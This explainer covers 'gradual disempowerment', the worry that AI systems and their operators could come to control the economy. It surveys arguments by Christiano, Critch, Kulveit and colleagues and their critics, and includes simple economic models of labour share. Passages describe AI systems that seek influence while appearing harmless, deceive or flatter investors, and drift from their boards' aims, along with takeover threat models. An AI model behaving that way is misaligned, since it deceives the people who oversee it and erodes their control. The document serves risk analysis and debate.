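# The concern that AI systems as a group could come to control the economy at human expense

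## What the worry is and how it differs from sudden takeover

Gradual disempowerment is a possible future in which AI systems take over people's roles in the economy, the state and culture, and people lose their influence in small steps without anyone seizing power. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues. Its economic side is the concern that large numbers of AI systems, or the firms that run them, could come to do most of the work, make most of the decisions and own most of the assets, until the economy no longer serves most people. No such economy exists, and the concern is an argument about where ordinary commercial incentives lead. Researchers disagree about how likely this outcome is and how bad it would be.

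Much of the argument depends on AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with tools such as email, a browser or a bank account. An agent can compare fares, book a flight and pay for it, while a simple chatbot only answers questions about flights. Large companies now release such assistants almost daily, as CBS News observed in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (October 2026), naming Meta's Muse, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's dots. An AI system's operator is the company, state or person that runs it and receives what it earns.

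### A battery company without people

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander described a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor hopes to improve human life, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, the shareholders are saving for retirement, and a mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. Then the company replaces the inventor with a program that searches for better designs, the workers with robots, and the chief executive with an algorithm. Each change is good for profits. An investment fund run by another algorithm buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated firms. If this happens everywhere, automated banks lend to automated companies that sell to other automated companies. The economy grows as it opens mines and builds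 railways and factories, but hardly any of this activity serves people.

*Gradual disempowerment*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how sensible decisions to adopt AI spread. A financial firm adopts AI trading systems that beat human traders and prospers, and its competitors adopt them too. The early adopters feel no loss of control, since they are winning. The difficulty appears later, when a company's board tries to go against the advice of its AI systems and the share price plummets because the AI systems had the better strategy.

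Alexander had doubts about part of this scenario. The first companies have to sell to people, later ones sell to companies that sell to people, and every chain of investment starts with human money, so humans should remain the ultimate owners. Alexander could see them dropping out only by accident. For instance, a company that turns steel into mining robots and a company that uses mining robots to produce steel could keep each other in business with no other customer. Alexander did not claim to know whether a whole economy could work this way.

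### Four steps

The scenario has four steps: replacement, delegation, transfer of ownership and lock-in. Replacement means that AI does work that people used to be paid to do. Delegation means that AI makes economic decisions that people used to make, such as what to buy, whom to hire and where to invest. The two often happen together, but either can happen without the other. A household that lets an AI agent choose its electricity supplier has delegated a decision without anyone losing a job, and a warehouse can replace its packers with robots while a human manager still makes the decisions.

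Transfer of ownership means that income, assets and spending move from people at large to operators or to AI systems. Economists track part of this shift through the labour share, the part of national income that people receive as pay for work. The rest, the capital share, goes to owners as profit, rent and interest. Suppose a country earns 100 in a year and pays 60 of it in wages and salaries, so the labour share is 60 percent and the capital share is 40 percent. If AI then takes over half of the paid work while output and wage rates stay the same, pay drops to 30 and owners receive 70.

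A falling labour share does not by itself mean that most people lose, because people can also own capital. Alexander imagined governments and charities giving every citizen a few shares in the automated economy. Capital's share of income would then be enormous, but the money would still reach households. This step of the argument therefore depends on who owns the capital, which the labour share does not measure.

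Lock-in means that human choice can no longer reverse the change. It turns a large economic shift into a permanent loss, and it needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone is not lock-in. People may hand over many decisions and still keep the right to overrule them, a workable replacement for the AI system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Lock-in begins when people can no longer realistically use these to reverse course. The fossil fuel industry is a rough example of how this can happen without machine intelligence. Critch and Russell (2023) note in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI, that although people built the industry, governments find it very hard to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with the regulators.

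Evidence for one step is therefore weak evidence for the next. A fall in hiring is relevant to whether machines are replacing workers, but it doesn't establish who owns the machines or whether a parliament could change course in ten years.

### Who would be in control

Writers on the subject differ on who would end up in control, often without saying so. Some think the AI systems themselves would. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a version of this view in *What failure looks like* (2019). Developers train AI systems by keeping whatever scores well on some objective. A system that sought influence for its own sake would also score well, because good performance brings a system more work and trust. Developers might then select for influence-seeking without knowing it. Such systems would make themselves useful, earn money for their owners and look harmless for as long as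 this helped them gain influence. Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce them.

Another answer is the operators of the AI systems. In 80,000 Hours' account, the systems deceive no one and follow human directions, and the corporations, governments and other institutions that deploy them gain significant power at first. If the process stopped there, wealth and authority would be extremely concentrated, but particular people would still be in charge.

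Another possibility is that no one would be in control, because competition would settle each decision in advance. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued for this in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant, which still arrives if someone wanders off and rejoins it, or if different people lead along the way. Critch argues that competitive pressure to produce works similarly. If one firm declines to automate its management, another firm does it and takes the customers. A small case has already occurred in the stock market. In the "flash crash" of 2010, as Critch and Russell recount, trading algorithms from many companies interacted in a way that took more than a trillion dollars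 off the value of US shares within minutes. No company had planned it, and none was mainly responsible. People were able to step in afterwards and reverse the damage, so the loss of control wasn't permanent.

One way to tell these answers apart is to ask what happens when an operator orders its AI systems to stop. If they evade the order, they hold control. If they stop and the operator can bear the losses, the operator holds control. If they stop and the operator goes out of business while its rivals carry on, the operator controlled its own machines but not the outcome. This last case describes the 80,000 Hours story of the board and the falling share price, in which every AI system is obedient. The answer can also change over time, since operators may have power early on and lose it as competition increases.

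### Comparison with sudden takeover

In a sudden takeover, the older and better-known fear, an AI system, or several acting together, quickly seizes decisive power over humanity against human wishes. Kulveit and colleagues describe the usual versions as following either a sharp rise in AI capabilities or a coordinated betrayal, sometimes after a period of deception. The table compares the typical forms of the two scenarios.

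| | Sudden takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A short time, often after a jump in capability | Small steps over years or longer |
| Intent | AI systems seek power, for itself or as a means to another goal | No one has to intend it; adopters want lower costs and better results |
| Coordination | One system, or several acting together | None needed; separate firms, states and buyers respond to the same pressures |
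| Visibility | Concealed beforehand, obvious once under way | Many steps are in plain view, but no single moment marks the loss |
| Would making each AI obedient prevent it? | Largely, yes | Not by itself |
| End state | AI holds power; people are dead or powerless | Anything from prosperous people with little say to extinction |

Speed is the most obvious difference and probably the least important. Critch treated the pace of AI progress and the number of powerful actors as separate matters, and held that competition could push people out in a fast transition as well as a slow one. A slow decline could also end in a sudden breakdown, which Christiano described as "going out with a whimper" leading to "going out with a bang". In his scenario, years of sensible adoption leave society so dependent on automated systems that it could not recover if many of them failed together. A war or natural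 disaster then sets off failures, and influence-seeking systems no longer have a reason to behave.

The row about obedience matters more because it determines what kind of work would help. Most technical research on AI safety tries to make an AI system do what its developers or operators intend. That is nearly all that preventing a sudden takeover requires, since an obedient system would seize power only if someone told it to. Kulveit and colleagues state that such methods are not sufficient against the gradual scenario, and Critch thought that aligning or shutting down particular systems or companies would not stop the process. On this view, an AI chief executive contributes to the process even when it raises profit exactly as its board asked.

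Christiano's position differs from the other two, though later writers often group all three together. He presented both the whimper and the bang as what follows if researchers fail to solve "intent alignment", the problem of getting AI to try to do what its operator wants. An AI adviser that leaves an investor with a false sense of influence is already misaligned in this sense. Christiano therefore locates the problem between a person and the AI meant to serve that person, whereas Critch and Kulveit and colleagues locate it in the interactions between people or firms, even if each has a perfectly aligned AI.

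### The word "doomerism"

People who fear an AI catastrophe are often called "doomers" and their view "doomerism". The word is used loosely, but it usually means the belief that advanced AI will probably destroy or overthrow humanity, most often by sudden takeover. Most people who use the word mean to dismiss the belief. On 14 September 2026, President Trump told a conference of technology executives by telephone that fears of an AI takeover were a "hoax" and that "the robots will not be taking over", as Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster*. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, has spoken of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden administration officials.

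A few people do accept the label "doomer". TechTarget, a technology news publisher, describes it as a name for an especially extreme group among those who worry about human extinction, and gives the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as an example. It adds that the word is more often an insult than a self-description, and one of its interviewees had never heard anyone in AI safety call themselves a doomer. Some people in the field also object to the word. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *some reasons to not say doomer*, argues that the label turns a belief someone holds on the evidence into part of their identity, and that the debate then splits into tribes. The label also conflates separate beliefs. The explainer *What is an "AI doomer"?* distinguishes people who think extinction is plausible enough to be worth some sacrifice to prevent, including many researchers and heads of AI companies,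 from the much smaller number who think it highly probable.

The word "doom" fits gradual disempowerment badly. A person could agree with Trump that the robots will not be taking over and still expect a handful of operators to own nearly everything. But the usage is spreading. CBS News called the gradual scenario an "AI doom scenario" in its headline and suggested it may be the hardest one to stop.

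### How bad it could get

Gradual loss of economic control differs from sudden takeover in how it happens, but not necessarily in how severe it is. Its possible outcomes vary widely, and the literature divides them into relative and absolute disempowerment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), a review of how researchers use the phrase "loss of control", traces this distinction to Kulveit and colleagues. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off than today, but steer a shrinking share of economic activity. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic needs or take any meaningful part in economic decisions.

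The labour share alone cannot show whether disempowerment is relative or absolute. If income in the invented country described earlier doubles from 100 to 200 while pay stays at 60, the labour share falls to 30 percent but no worker is poorer, which points towards relative disempowerment. If income stays at 100 and pay falls to 30, the labour share is also 30 percent, but people who live on wages have lost half their pay, which points towards absolute disempowerment.

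Sources disagree on whether relative disempowerment is a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours allows that some versions could look like a utopia, with people flourishing in a society managed by benevolent AI systems, and that humanity might one day choose this. It worries about an unintentional handover that few people would endorse. Sienicki and Sienicki treat a permanent loss of human influence over civilisation's course, with no realistic way to restore it, as the same kind of catastrophe as extinction or irreversible collapse, even if people survive in material comfort. By that definition, relative disempowerment is a catastrophe if it is locked in.

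Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the gradual path could plausibly end in human extinction. Human life takes a large amount of the world's resources, and people who can no longer obtain them may become unable to feed or protect themselves. Critch's stories end in extinction too, with farmland, drinking water and even oxygen running down because machines, unlike people, do not need them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that human populations are scattered, live in very different circumstances and adapt, so an argument for extinction has to explain why survival, adaptation and intervention would all fail. An argument for a lasting loss of influence does not have to explain most of this.

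### Where the idea came from

The fear that machines will displace their makers is older than computers. Critch and Russell trace it to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 and, among scientists, to Alan Turing in 1951 and Norbert Wiener in 1960. Wiener worried about whether the purpose people put into a machine would be the one they really had. The economic version is recent. Alexander's 2016 essay describes most of it, but he did not expect it to come true. He thought it more likely that a superintelligent AI would emerge from a laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy around it. If AI instead improved quickly but without an intelligence explosion, he thought an ascended economy was the outcome to expect.

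Christiano's 2019 essay described a gradual loss of human control, and argued that failure would probably not look like the stock image of a malicious AI catching its creators by surprise. Trial and error on a huge scale makes machine learning very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure over short periods, but much less useful for goals that are hard to measure. For example, reported crime is easier to reduce than actual crime, and wealth on paper is easier to increase than effective control over resources. As more of society relies on such optimisation, the measurements diverge from what people care about. Effective ownership can then change without any change in legal ownership. Investors still "own" shares in ever more profitable companies, but advisers manipulate them into believing that their money has an effect. People really do get richer for a while, so educated opinion remains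 sincerely divided over whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that it is.

In 2021 Critch shifted attention from the machines to the competition between those who use them, with the story of a "production web", a network of automated companies that trade among themselves and need nothing from anyone outside. In one version of the story, software replaces managers first; in another, it replaces engineers first; in a third, the banks automate and keep pace. Because every version has the same outcome, Critch thought that the order of events and the identity of the actors matter little. The stories cannot prove this, since Critch chose how they end. Two years later Critch and Russell included the idea in a wider classification of harms from AI, sorted by whose actions lead to them. The production web falls under "diffusion of responsibility", the only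 one of the six categories in which no identifiable group is mainly accountable for the technology.

Kulveit and colleagues then named the concern and made a general argument for it. Earlier writers had mostly described companies, but Kulveit and colleagues treated the economy, culture and the state as systems that can each drift away from human interests and weaken the others' resistance. A conference version, *Position* (2025), was published in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. In the same year, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh drew a similar contrast between "decisive" and "accumulative" risk. Kasirzadeh's accumulative path differs in that it ends with society collapsing after many lesser harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, wear down its resilience.

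Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects from a social science perspective that both accounts contain only feedback that makes matters worse and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In the past, people have reinterpreted, fought over and redirected new technologies. Jedlička expects major social conflict over AI, some of it before the most capable systems arrive, because people will see them coming. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

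The objection weakens any account in which the four steps follow one another automatically, but it is less damaging to the idea as a whole. Christiano foresaw populist movements for reform and states that would try to slow the process, but expected the movements to be badly directed and the states to fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process, and reply that companies that profit from replacing people will use the proceeds to influence policy and public opinion. Jedlička does not show that resistance would succeed either. The historical cases are meant to illustrate patterns, and Jedlička's own list of social mechanisms includes path dependence and lock-in. Some people will certainly resist, but their influence depends on what they still have to bargain with once firms and governments can do without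 their work.

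## The argument that an economy serves people only while it needs them

Most people's bargaining power comes from their work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that an economy serves people largely because it cannot run without them, and that AI could remove this reason. They make six claims about society as a whole. Applied to the economy alone, these amount to five premises and a conclusion:

1. The economy broadly gives people what they want, though nothing guarantees that it always will.
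2. People keep it that way partly through deliberate choices and partly because production needs their work and thought.
3. If production needs people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Markets already reward some things that harm people, and AI systems would pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The economy, the state and culture affect one another, so a loss of human influence in one makes losses in the others more likely.
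6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

The premises describe what follows if AI displaces people. Kulveit and colleagues argue separately that pressures to adopt AI would lead firms to let displacement go that far. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, accepts nearly all of this. He adds the assumption, unstated in their paper, that owners will increasingly let AI systems act without direct control, because owners who insist on control will lose to those who don't. The argument begins with replacement and delegation and ends in lock-in. No one has to be in control at the end, because each firm, state and household only follows its own incentives.

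### Explicit and implicit control

People exert explicit control when they deliberately try to steer the economy, such as by boycotting a company, going on strike, refusing to work in an industry they dislike, paying more for goods that match their values, or voting for a government that will regulate. Implicit control doesn't require that intent. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee, which depends on farmers, agricultural scientists, transport workers and baristas, most of whom are simply earning a living. The customer gets the coffee because they have money to pay for it, and that money comes mainly from their own work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of national output and pay for work about 60 percent. Firms therefore make what people want without anyone planning it.

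A strike shows how much explicit control depends on implicit control. It works because the employer loses output while the workers stay away. If AI could take over their work the next morning, the employer would lose little. A boycott likewise loses force as the boycotters' share of total spending falls.

However, being needed and being served are less closely linked than the argument implies. Slave plantations depended heavily on their workers but treated them appallingly. Children and pensioners do little paid work, yet most rich countries look after them fairly well. Kulveit and colleagues accept that economies and states have done terrible things while depending on people, but reply that this dependence limited the harm, because a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. The pensioners, though, live among relatives and fellow voters who do work, and no country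 has had a population made up entirely of dependants. Oil states come closest, since their governments can live on oil revenue instead of their citizens' work, but they are only a partial match.

### Four pressures to adopt AI

Competition is the most important pressure in the argument, because a firm whose managers review every decision can lose customers to a rival whose AI system decides faster and better. AI is also easier to scale, since a firm can get a hundred more copies of a program by paying for computing power, whereas to hire a hundred more accountants it has to find people with years of training. Investors therefore have good reason to put their money into firms that use AI.

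Gaps in regulation make human workers relatively expensive. Employers have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions and follow safety rules, and the state taxes their workers' pay. AI systems that do the same work carry few of these costs. Investment in human skills can also fall before a machine is able to do the job, a pattern that Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". A student who expects AI to translate well in five years won't train as a translator, and an agency won't pay to train one. The shortage of translators then gives the agency another reason to use AI. Disinvestment also contributes to lock-in, since people cannot quickly take back work that few of them have learned to do.

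The argument doesn't require AI that works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, argues that people will probably lose out to teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. Such teams can drive out people who work without AI if they are more efficient, even if their output reflects human values less well.

Kulveit and colleagues do not measure how strong these pressures are. Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that the discussion is too abstract to show why anyone would face a strong incentive to, for example, stop growing food. It is easy to see why a firm would automate its accounts, but the argument needs a more detailed explanation of why an economy would stop feeding its customers.

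### The production web

The most detailed story is Critch's production web. It begins with software that studies a company's cash flow, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also direct their staff and resolve conflicts for them. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in materials, property, construction and utilities, begin to trade mainly with each other because they close deals faster. With robotic factories, they can soon make almost anything without outside suppliers. One of them develops a version of the software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years nearly all the human workers have left, with generous retirement packages.

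At this stage people seem to be doing well, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. Competition law doesn't help, because authorities look for harm to consumers, and low prices make that hard to prove. Because banks are too slow, the companies switch to digital currencies, leaving auditors little to examine. In another version, the banks keep up and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time people agree that something is wrong, the companies' facilities are well defended and supply so many basic needs that governments see no way to close them without a civil war.

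The example runs through all four steps, and no system in it sets out to harm anyone. Competition keeps the process going by removing whatever slows production.

The story is weakest in explaining why an AI chief executive that wants what the shareholders want wouldn't warn them that the company is using up their drinking water. A possible answer is that boards give up these conversations themselves. A weekly review slows the company down, so the directors make it monthly and then yearly, while wishing that rival boards would stop doing the same. But an AI system that keeps its directors satisfied while drifting away from what they want is not really obedient. Critch's own description supports this objection, since the companies' true objectives are opaque products of training that no board chose. The production web shows how harm could arise without harmful intent, but not that the harm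 would still occur if every system faithfully served its owners.

The argument also assumes that competition punishes even a modest concern for people. Suppose all investors earn the same rate of return and most reinvest 99 percent of their earnings, but one reinvests 95 percent and spends the rest on human needs. By the time the others' wealth has grown 10,000-fold, this investor's has grown about 6,900-fold. The investor falls behind, but slowly. Competition would be much harsher if human approval delayed every deal, or if a small lead allowed one firm to capture a whole market. The argument depends on such conditions being common.

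### What Critch adds to Christiano

Christiano argues that machine learning favours goals that are easy to measure, which explains how a company's aims could begin to diverge from what people want. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages, see which ones work and improve them. It is much harder to help Bob find out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because there is no quick way to measure whether the help succeeded.

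Profit is a measurable proxy for value to customers, and it works tolerably well while the easiest way to earn money is to make something useful. But a system that searches through enough strategies will also find profitable ones that involve manipulating customers, influencing regulators or stealing. Christiano expects people to correct such problems for a while by improving the measurements and banning the worst practices, until the system becomes too complex for human reasoning and people have to automate the corrections as well. The automated corrections then optimize for some easily measured goal of their own.

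In Christiano's account, the people who should act have a distorted picture of what is happening. Critch adds that understanding the problem might not be enough. In Critch's production web, an owner could see the whole process clearly and still be unable to leave it, because a rival would take over the business. Critch therefore wants agreements that limit competition as well as better-designed AI. Both accounts are mainly about delegation, but Christiano's leaves more room for AI systems to end up in control.

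### Would people notice and stop it?

Davidson expects that a gradual process would give people time to study the problem and respond, with help from AI. Few leaders would have to agree, because only a few states and companies lead the field. Cooperation would also be easier to sustain because these leaders would deal with each other repeatedly, and anyone who broke an agreement could expect retaliation.

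In an August 2026 critique, Jedlička argues that the gradual scenarios leave out opposition, and describes several social mechanisms that could slow or redirect the process. One is interpretation, since people act on what they believe is happening. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail if enough customers withdraw their money, and workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even if poor management was the real cause. Such beliefs have often led to collective action. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to obtain rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that AI now threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. Politics could divide between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend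 on the industry, and people who have lost jobs or independence to it.

Countries would also respond differently. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, which might help it absorb job losses. China's Communist Party could restrict AI by command, while the United States leaves more to companies. Jedlička therefore thinks a single worldwide slide into disempowerment is unlikely and expects many branching paths. One of them is a "social singularity", in which the expectation of extremely powerful AI changes society so much that people redirect or halt its development before it arrives.

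It is less clear whether such opposition would work. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because studios needed scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that kind of leverage. Differences between countries may not help either. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries hold back and become poorer, the most powerful economies could be in the states where people have the least influence. Jedlička gives no probabilities, and accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts them.

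Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* that visible crises draw governments' attention away from slow risks. In this account, each emergency takes money and skilled analysts away from prevention, until public institutions have no one left who could challenge an AI system's decisions. In Sahoo's simulation, this becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years with common safeguards. These figures follow from equations that Sahoo wrote to represent the mechanism, so they illustrate the claim but are not evidence for it.

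The history of tobacco offers evidence for both sides. Kulveit and colleagues cite the industry's long campaign to influence governments and public attitudes as a case of economic power spreading into politics and culture. Yet many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily, restricted advertising and banned smoking in public buildings while the industry was still rich. This shows that people can act against a wealthy industry, but it took them decades, the harm showed up in death statistics, and no economy depended on cigarettes to run.

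### Would loyal AI advisers help?

Davidson doubts that the heads of governments and AI companies would lose power if developers made AI systems honest and loyal to their users, because those systems would warn them in time. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The economist Tyler Cowen is also unconvinced. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), on the blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen expects many competing AI systems, widespread human ownership and lasting checks and balances. Cowen thinks AI systems in China and America are unlikely to conspire with each other, and notes that individuals seldom face a society united against them, though they could never resist one.

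Mowshowitz replies that the gradual scenario involves no conspiracy. It can begin in the world Cowen describes, where everyone has a superhuman AI system that obeys only its user. A company that keeps people involved in its decisions loses to one that doesn't. So an honest AI adviser could correctly tell a chief executive that it will end badly if every firm delegates its decisions to AI, and that this firm should delegate at once, yet the warning would not protect the executive.

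This reply is strong for a single firm but much weaker for a government. A government can impose the same rule on all competing firms, which no single firm can do, and there are only a few leading states. Loyal advisers would therefore help most where their users have the power to make binding agreements. This suggests that operators and governments would keep control, while people without that power might still lose theirs.

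AI advisers could also fail to warn people. In trying to improve the argument for gradual disempowerment, Davidson imagines customers who prefer assistants that flatter them and play down the danger, and companies that sell what customers prefer. Asking for a second opinion may not solve this. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out that AI agents with shared weaknesses can all make the same mistake with high confidence, which looks like agreement to a human supervisor. A board that checks its AI system's plan with five similar systems may get the same error from all of them.

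### Would votes and laws keep their force?

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, acknowledges the fear that AI could come to control much of the economy. It responds that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. If so, people's loss of economic influence need not be permanent.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that votes have force partly because states depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, and a government that angers enough of the population may have nobody willing to defend it. AI could supply the revenue, administration and security forces instead. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws meant. Mowshowitz puts less weight on taxes and more on ordinary people's ability to rebel or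 stop working. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the possible result as people keeping formal authority after they have lost effective influence.

David Duvenaud, a co-author of the Kulveit paper, offered two historical parallels in an interview with Robert Wiblin. English aristocrats owned the land and had political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings once held absolute power and later became figureheads. The aristocrats are the better example, because they fell behind without anyone taking their land. The monarchy does show that a title can outlast the power that once came with it, but England's kings lost that power to people who had power of their own. Parliament defeated Charles I in war and had him executed, and James II lost the throne in 1688. Later kings had seen what could happen if they resisted.

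Neither parallel shows that everyone would lose influence. Davidson accepts that a state might neglect its citizens once it no longer needs their work, but sees no reason why the people formally in charge would lose control of AI systems that obey them. The small group operating those systems would then rule, and most people would still be disempowered.

### Slow adoption and the cost of mistakes

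In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI is an unstoppable force. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly over decades while people remained in charge. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting them across the economy. Progress in the first can be much faster than in the other two. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric power because owners had to redesign buildings, reorganise production and train workers. Rapid advances in AI since the essay appeared do not refute this part of the argument, which is about how quickly organisations can change.

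Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to spend a growing share of their work directing and supervising AI. Organisations can limit what a system has access to, monitor it, audit it and install automatic shut-offs, and none of these measures requires the system to have perfect goals. Their essay still treats inequality, job losses and concentrated power as serious risks, even if AI is a normal technology.

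The essay also disputes that competition rewards recklessness. It argues that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business in important tasks, and that regulators can punish it where the market does not. Uber and Cruise, for example, gave up their robotaxi programmes after serious accidents, while Waymo, which had a better safety record, expanded. Courts can punish smaller errors too. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount.

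This is good evidence against the claim that firms must delegate as fast as possible, but weaker evidence about how far delegation will eventually go. Customers and courts punish mistakes, and this pressure favors delegation once AI makes fewer mistakes than people. A hospital could then be sued for letting a tired doctor overrule a more accurate system. In the production web scenario, the products are good and cheap, so customers have nothing to complain about for years.

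Slow adoption also fits the gradual scenario, which does not depend on speed. Narayanan and Kapoor add a reason to think that people would remain useful as supervisors, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect AI work to become too fast, extensive and complex for people to oversee. They therefore disagree about whether human supervisors will keep catching errors that automated ones miss. If they do, the economy still needs people, and implicit control survives. But if firms employ supervisors only because the law requires it, the jobs depend on voters' power to keep that law.

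### What would count against each premise

Most of the premises are at least partly empirical, but the claim that today's economy broadly serves people also depends on a judgement about whose wants matter and how well an economy should meet them. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring, among other things, the share of output that comes from AI (counted separately from labour and capital), the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. These measurements would track delegation and the transfer of ownership, but they would not show whether people could still reverse course, which requires evidence from attempts to do so. The table breaks the argument into claims that evidence could contradict.

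| Claim | When evidence could settle it | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The economy serves people because it needs their work | Only partly before AI does most work | Populations whose work is no longer needed keep their income, services and political rights through several changes of government |
| Competition forces firms to delegate | Now, industry by industry | Firms that require human approval for major decisions hold their market share, even where AI makes fewer errors than people |
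| AI pursues harmful rewards more effectively than people do | Now, in trials and in business | Automated firms mislead customers and break rules no more often than comparable firms run by people |
| Economic power spreads into politics and culture | Over years | Governments pass and enforce costly limits on AI companies while those companies grow richer and lobby against them |
| People cannot reverse the change | Only after an attempt | A large economy takes important decisions back from AI systems, bears the cost and does not lose out to its rivals |

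## Economic models of who earns and owns when machines replace labour

Economists have modelled parts of this argument mathematically. Most of their models assume that AI can do much or all paid work, then derive the effects on wages, profits and ownership. The models are therefore useful for studying replacement and the transfer of ownership, but of little use for studying delegation or lock-in.

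### How easily machines can replace workers

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily producers can swap one input for another. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 5 percent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 0.5. If they use 20 percent more, it is 2. Firms mostly need machines and workers together when the elasticity is below one, as with a taxi and its driver, and can mostly replace workers with machines when it is above one, as with a driverless taxi.

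In a constant-elasticity economy this number never changes. Output Y depends on capital K and labour L, where σ is the elasticity and a is a weight that sets how much capital matters:

Y = [a × K^r + (1 − a) × L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

If competition pays each input what its last unit adds to output, then:

labour share = 1 / [1 + (a / (1 − a)) × (K / L)^r]

Suppose capital K and labour L both start at 1 and a is one third, so the labour share is two thirds. Capital then grows tenfold while the number of workers stays the same. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, r is −1 and the labour share rises to 1 / (1 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 95 percent. With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and the labour share falls to 1 / (1 + 0.5 × 3.16), or about 39 percent.

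| After capital grows tenfold | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share (was 67%) | 95% | 67% | 39% |
| Output | up 43% | up 115% | up 196% |
| Wage per worker | up 104% | up 115% | up 72% |
| Total income of capital owners | down 80% | up 115% | up 444% |

Wages rise in all three columns. At an elasticity of 2, workers earn 72 percent more than before but receive a much smaller share of the total, which is relative disempowerment without absolute loss.

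At an elasticity of 0.5, the owners lose. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explain why with the example of a desert where a few people own all the oases. Each owner gains by digging another oasis, but if they all keep digging, the price of water falls faster than the supply grows, so their combined income drops and everyone else gets cheap water. Trammell and Patel argue that labour has so far limited inequality from capital in the same way, because more machines made workers scarcer and better paid. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the US economy. Those estimates come from 1961 to 2017, when machines needed people to run them, so they are weak evidence about machines that can run without people.

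### When human thinking stops being scarce

A single elasticity hides the difference between a machine and the intelligence that directs it. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, separate the two:

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

Here K is physical capital, including robots and computers, H is human cognitive work, and G combines human and AI thinking into one supply of instructions. Machines and instructions need each other, since a robot arm is useless without something to direct it. The model's results depend on G, and Growiec and colleagues consider three stages of AI:

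- AI is a tool that people use, and all essential work still needs human thought.
- AI does some essential tasks alone, but others still need a person.
- AI can do every essential task alone.

The first two stages both end with AI abundant, human thought still scarce, and people keeping a stable share of income. In the second stage, the share that goes to AI software may rise for a long time before it shrinks towards zero. In the third stage, the human share shrinks towards zero instead.

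The software's share of income also shrinks in the third stage. A program can be copied onto any suitable computer, so hardware is the scarce input, and nearly all income goes to the owners of computers, robots and other physical capital. This happens only if the supply of machine thinking outgrows the supply of machines. Until then, the owners of the best AI models could earn a great deal.

### Wages that rise and then collapse

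*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the path to the third stage. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task people can. The model divides all work into small tasks of varying complexity. In the model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time.

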